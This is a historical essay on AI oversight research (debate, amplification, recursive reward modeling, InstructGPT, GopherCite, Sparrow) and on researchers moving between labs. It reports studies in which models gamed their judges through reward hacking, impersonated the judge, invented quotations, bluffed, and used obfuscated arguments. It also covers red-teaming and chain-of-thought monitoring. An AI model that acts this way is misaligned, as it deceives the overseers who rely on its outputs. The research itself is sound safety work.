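The main worry about recursive reward modeling is that errors accumulate. If A₁ misses a flaw in A₂'s work, the user rewards A₂ for it, and A₂ then helps to judge A₃. Leike and colleagues called this an important open question. They suggested using several agents to check one another, or training agents to look for earlier mistakes. They argued that if each step could keep errors within bounds, one could show that the whole series is aligned, as in a proof by induction, but they offered no evidence that each step could do so.

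Amplification fails if important tasks can't be split into parts. Christiano and colleagues replied that the split need not be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the agent can still learn from them. They pointed out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which copies of one agent would not have. This makes it plausible that tasks can be split when people already share out the work, such as assessing a transit plan, but less so for judgments that depend on an expert's intuition.

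Debate's most serious problem emerged from experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they had countered several dishonest tactics. For example, debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules were changed to let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, long arguments with an error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long argument that is correct.

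Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A liar claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick, but the physics arguments were much harder to tell from honest ones. They believed the problem could limit amplification as well. The PSPACE result does not help, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the error.

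*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA case, Bob could give both claims middling probabilities, and Alice couldn't reliably correct him without factoring the number.

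They proved that an honest Bob can win on average with computing power comparable to Alice's. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. The method therefore rejects some true arguments, which makes it less useful but not less safe. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors corrected it.

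### Research on debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at Google DeepMind now do much of the work on debate, an idea that began at OpenAI. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved that a human judge needs to read only a tiny part of a debate. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit with a million logic gates, the judge reads at most about 23 bits. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not address obfuscated arguments.

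Experiments on whether debate helps judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and reports that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but not consistently when everyone had the same information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible reason. In its test, one model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, although in theory debate's power comes from having many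 rounds.

Carro and colleagues also tested human judges, in experiments with 507 participants. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. The gain from debate is encouraging, though random guessing would score 50%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

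*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of debate as a training method. The DeepMind team trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the training used the correct answers.

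The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the team limited it to 150 words. With a weaker judge it invented quotations and bluffed. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. This supports the concern behind DeepMind's 2018 question about persuasion. DeepMind's other question remains open because they tested only mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

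## Researchers who moved between the labs, 2019 to 2021

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, brought the method to DeepMind when he left OpenAI in 2019. Jan Leike, first author of the recursive reward modeling paper, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021. Beth Barnes had made the same move before him. Interviews and biographies confirm these three moves, but others may have changed labs too.

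### Barnes, Irving and Leike

Barnes was research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, before she joined OpenAI, according to a 2021 episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Irving hired her at OpenAI to study debate with human participants, so OpenAI must have recruited her by 2019. For debates about physics, she found judges who knew little physics on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Debate was easier to test with people than iterated amplification because it needs only two debaters and a judge. Testing an amplification tree of 30 subquestions would have required 30 people, since nobody answering one subquestion should know the context of the others.

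A limited search found no explanation from Barnes of why she changed labs. She told AXRP that she was drawn to debate because, if people don't lean even slightly towards the truth when two equally matched debaters argue before them, "it seems like we're kind of screwed overall". In April 2021 she was still at OpenAI but no longer worked on debate.

Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, he recalled in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. He led the Reflection team and was still speaking for OpenAI on 24 April 2019. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) puts his time there at two years, which fits with him leaving later in 2019. He later led the Scalable Alignment team at DeepMind.

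Irving doesn't seem to have given a public reason for moving from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 either, though two of his later remarks could be mistaken for one. He told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei had already disagreed about alignment in 2018 or 2019, when they sketched the problem on blackboards. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew. Irving expected this to stop holding somewhere above human level, where no training data exists. But he did not connect the disagreement with his leaving. In *Why I joined AISI*, he also wrote that market forces put labs under constant pressure to choose speed over caution, but he gave that as his reason for leaving industry for government in 2024, five years after he joined DeepMind.

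Leike had spent four years at DeepMind working on learning from human feedback and recursive reward modeling, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The search found no stated reason for his move. In 2019 he argued that alignment researchers should work inside the project that builds AGI, but that would explain the move only if he had come to think OpenAI was more likely than DeepMind to build it.

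### Departures from OpenAI, 2020–2021

Leike joined OpenAI as several of his former co-authors were leaving. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which now competes with both labs. Paul Christiano left in January 2021 and by April was starting his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center.

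The announcement presented the split as friendly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" for years to come, and Amodei told his colleagues that they all shared the same goal. The only hint of a difference is the remark about products, because OpenAI was then putting research, product and partnerships under one executive, Mira Murati. But a company's farewell notice is poor evidence of why people leave. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that his group had strongly believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scaling them up would not be enough without work on alignment.

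By the end of 2021 the six authors of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences worked at four organisations:

| Author | Employer in 2017 | Employer at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI |
| Tom Brown | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | Probably DeepMind |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | DeepMind |
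| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The source for Martic's entry is a DeepMind paper he wrote with Legg and others in March 2021. All three OpenAI authors had left, and the only one of the six still working at OpenAI had come from DeepMind. The three researchers who wrote the debate paper had also left. The last known joint paper dates from November 2018, before any of these researchers had moved, so their departures don't seem to explain why the joint papers stopped.

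### OpenAI: summarising books and following instructions

In September 2021 OpenAI published an experiment that combined human feedback with the splitting of tasks. To judge a summary of a novel, a person would normally have to read the novel, which takes hours. Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this by working upwards from short passages:

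1. A program cut the book into sections, and a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, summarised each one.
2. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.
3. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, and a reward model learned from their comparisons. They had to read only the text that the model was summarising at that step.

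The team tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. People who had read a whole book rated its summary from 1 to 7. Summaries written by people averaged about 6. The best model earned a 6 on roughly 5% of the books and a 5 on roughly 15%. So the model could learn from people who had read only fragments, but it rarely did as well as someone who had read the book. Errors in the early summaries could also carry over into later ones, which was the main worry about recursive reward modeling.

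Leike and Christiano both co-wrote the paper, and its design includes elements of both their proposals, namely Christiano's splitting of tasks and the reward models in Leike's agenda. But the project was not a result of Leike's arrival. Irving said in the AXRP episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that he and his colleagues had chosen summarisation as a test case while he was still at OpenAI. They thought of it as a closed task, in which a judge needs only the article and the summary.

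InstructGPT brought the 2017 method into a commercial product. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which continues a text but often doesn't do what the user asks. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team used these rankings for RLHF. Many of the requests came from developers who paid to use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API).

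The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It showed little improvement on social bias and would often follow harmful instructions. The results were evidence that human feedback makes a model more useful on tasks people can judge. The study did not test scalable oversight, because the contractors judged the answers without AI help.

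Leike helped develop InstructGPT and later ChatGPT, according to his biography on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Christiano is also an author of the InstructGPT paper, although he had left OpenAI more than a year before it appeared.

### DeepMind: building towards debate

Irving's early work at DeepMind turned towards language. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Zachary Kenton, Irving and four colleagues argued that a system that only produces text can still do harm. Such a system might deceive or manipulate people, produce harmful content, or find loopholes in its training objective, without anyone intending it. They reported no experiments, but argued that safety researchers should study these systems as well as the agents that act directly in the world, which had received most of their attention.

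Irving said on the AXRP podcast that he concentrated on language because, to do what people want, a system has to ask them and talk through the difficulties, and people do this in words. He, Christiano and Amodei had reached this view at OpenAI after working on thought experiments and toy models. Christiano and a colleague had tried human feedback on language models in 2017, but it had not worked.

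In July 2022, Irving said he was still working on debate but had not yet built the full system, with long arguments over many rounds. His team was building parts it would need. A debate must end in claims that a person can check, and there are too few facts that everybody knows to rely on those alone. So DeepMind trained GopherCite, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to back its answers with quotations from web pages.

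In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Jacob Menick, Maja Trebacz and colleagues trained GopherCite with human comparisons of its answers. Raters found its answers plausible and supported by the quotations it gave on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the model skipped the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. But a quotation can support a false claim, and the model did worse on questions chosen to invite common misconceptions.

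GopherCite also grew out of a problem that Irving had found with summarisation, OpenAI's test case. He told AXRP that summarisation turned out not to be a closed task, because a good summary may need information from outside the article, such as a definition of jargon or an exchange rate for converting a sum of money. People could ask about anything if the model could look things up, and he expected this to reveal practical problems that would not show up in a narrower task.

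Another project dealt with failures that people rarely come across. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez, Irving and colleagues had one model write questions designed to make another misbehave. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flagged the bad answers. Irving said the method generates something like a million questions, and the classifier can be fairly crude as long as it misses few bad answers. People then check the much smaller number of answers it flags.

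In September 2022, Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese and colleagues published *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which described Sparrow, a chatbot that combined several of these methods. They gave Sparrow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. People compared its replies in some conversations and tried to make it break a particular rule in others. The team trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgment. Sparrow gave plausible answers supported by evidence to 78% of factual questions, and people trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

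Irving later gave 80,000 Hours an example of how narrow such training can be. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He offers this as one reason for his old doubts about Amodei's view, though results from a 2022 model can't establish how well much stronger models generalise.

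DeepMind explained how the parts fitted together in a hiring notice from about the same time. Irving's Scalable Alignment team wanted agents to explain themselves, cite evidence and argue against their own mistakes. An agent could invent a justification after the fact, so the team also needed ways to tie explanations to the agent's real reasoning. That reasoning might run to terabytes, more than anyone could read, and debate was one way to pick out what mattered. Red teaming would look for the rare failures that remained. The team was also hiring cognitive scientists to run experiments involving only people, much as Barnes had done at OpenAI.

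Irving now thought it was "just not the right thing to do" for the human judge to only listen and then decide, as in the 2018 paper. He said judges need to ask questions and say what they think so far, in case they have misunderstood. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that a debater that learns more about the judge may get better at manipulating them. Irving replied that he would not feel safe with a malicious debater that was harmless only because it understood people badly, and that the rules of the game should make honesty the winning strategy. He was fairly confident that future models would criticise themselves, but less sure that they would do it through debate.

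### Signs of competition

Competition between the labs became more commercial in these years. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. Microsoft, a competitor of DeepMind's owner Google, invested $1 billion that July. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3 and sold access to it through an API, its first commercial product. DeepMind described Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model behind GopherCite, in December 2021. Neither lab published its model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run it.

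The safety teams therefore experimented on different models, which they could not exchange, and sometimes did similar work. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) appeared three months before DeepMind's GopherCite. Both models answered questions with references to web pages and learned from human comparisons, but WebGPT browsed the web itself, while GopherCite worked from search results. People preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. In June 2022 a team at OpenAI that included Leike published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, in which a model pointed out flaws in summaries to help people judge them. Irving was pursuing the same idea at DeepMind.

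These parallel projects are weak evidence of rivalry between the teams. Both teams had worked from the same ideas since 2018, and each now had a language model to try them on, so similar experiments were likely even without a race. Both also published their methods. When Irving described the state of debate research on AXRP, he brought up Barnes and Christiano's work at OpenAI, including the obstacle they had not overcome.

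The teams competed most clearly in hiring. OpenAI lost the leader of Reflection to DeepMind, and DeepMind later lost the leader of its agent alignment group to OpenAI. No source consulted here describes a bidding war or bad feeling over these moves, but researchers would be unlikely to voice such complaints on a podcast.

The rivalry between the companies also affected safety research because some of that research had commercial value. A method that made customers prefer one language model to another could make money, unlike a simulated backflip. When Filan asked Irving whether his research might speed up AI in general, Irving said that techniques that get strong performance from a weak human signal also improve capabilities, and that he had chosen to accept that trade-off. Two years later, Irving wrote that he thought the arguments for such work were often correct but had found them "uneasy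 to live in day to day".

### Later careers and a new joint paper

Irving joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute in April 2024. In May 2026 he announced that he was leaving, and he told 80,000 Hours that he had family reasons, as it was better for his partner to be back in the US. He is a co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the alignment of superintelligent AI, with an emphasis on mathematical theory. Irving wrote in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the nonprofit was first called Sequent and changed its name two weeks later because a friend's startup was already using that one. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $52 million of the grant depends on the nonprofit's hiring and computing needs. The founders chose to stay outside the AI labs partly because "We might need to yell" if alignment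 proves too hard.

Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the lab set up in 2023 to work out within four years how to align superintelligent AI. He resigned in May 2024, writing on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, where Amodei and Brown already worked. According to his undated MATS biography, he co-leads the Alignment Science team there.

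Safety researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published together again in July 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has about forty authors from these labs, Anthropic, the UK institute and other organisations. They argue that people can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and they ask developers not to lose this ability through careless training. The paper sets out a shared position and research questions but has no joint experiment like those of 2017 and 2018. Irving, Barnes and Legg all signed it, but only Legg had also co-written the 2017 paper.
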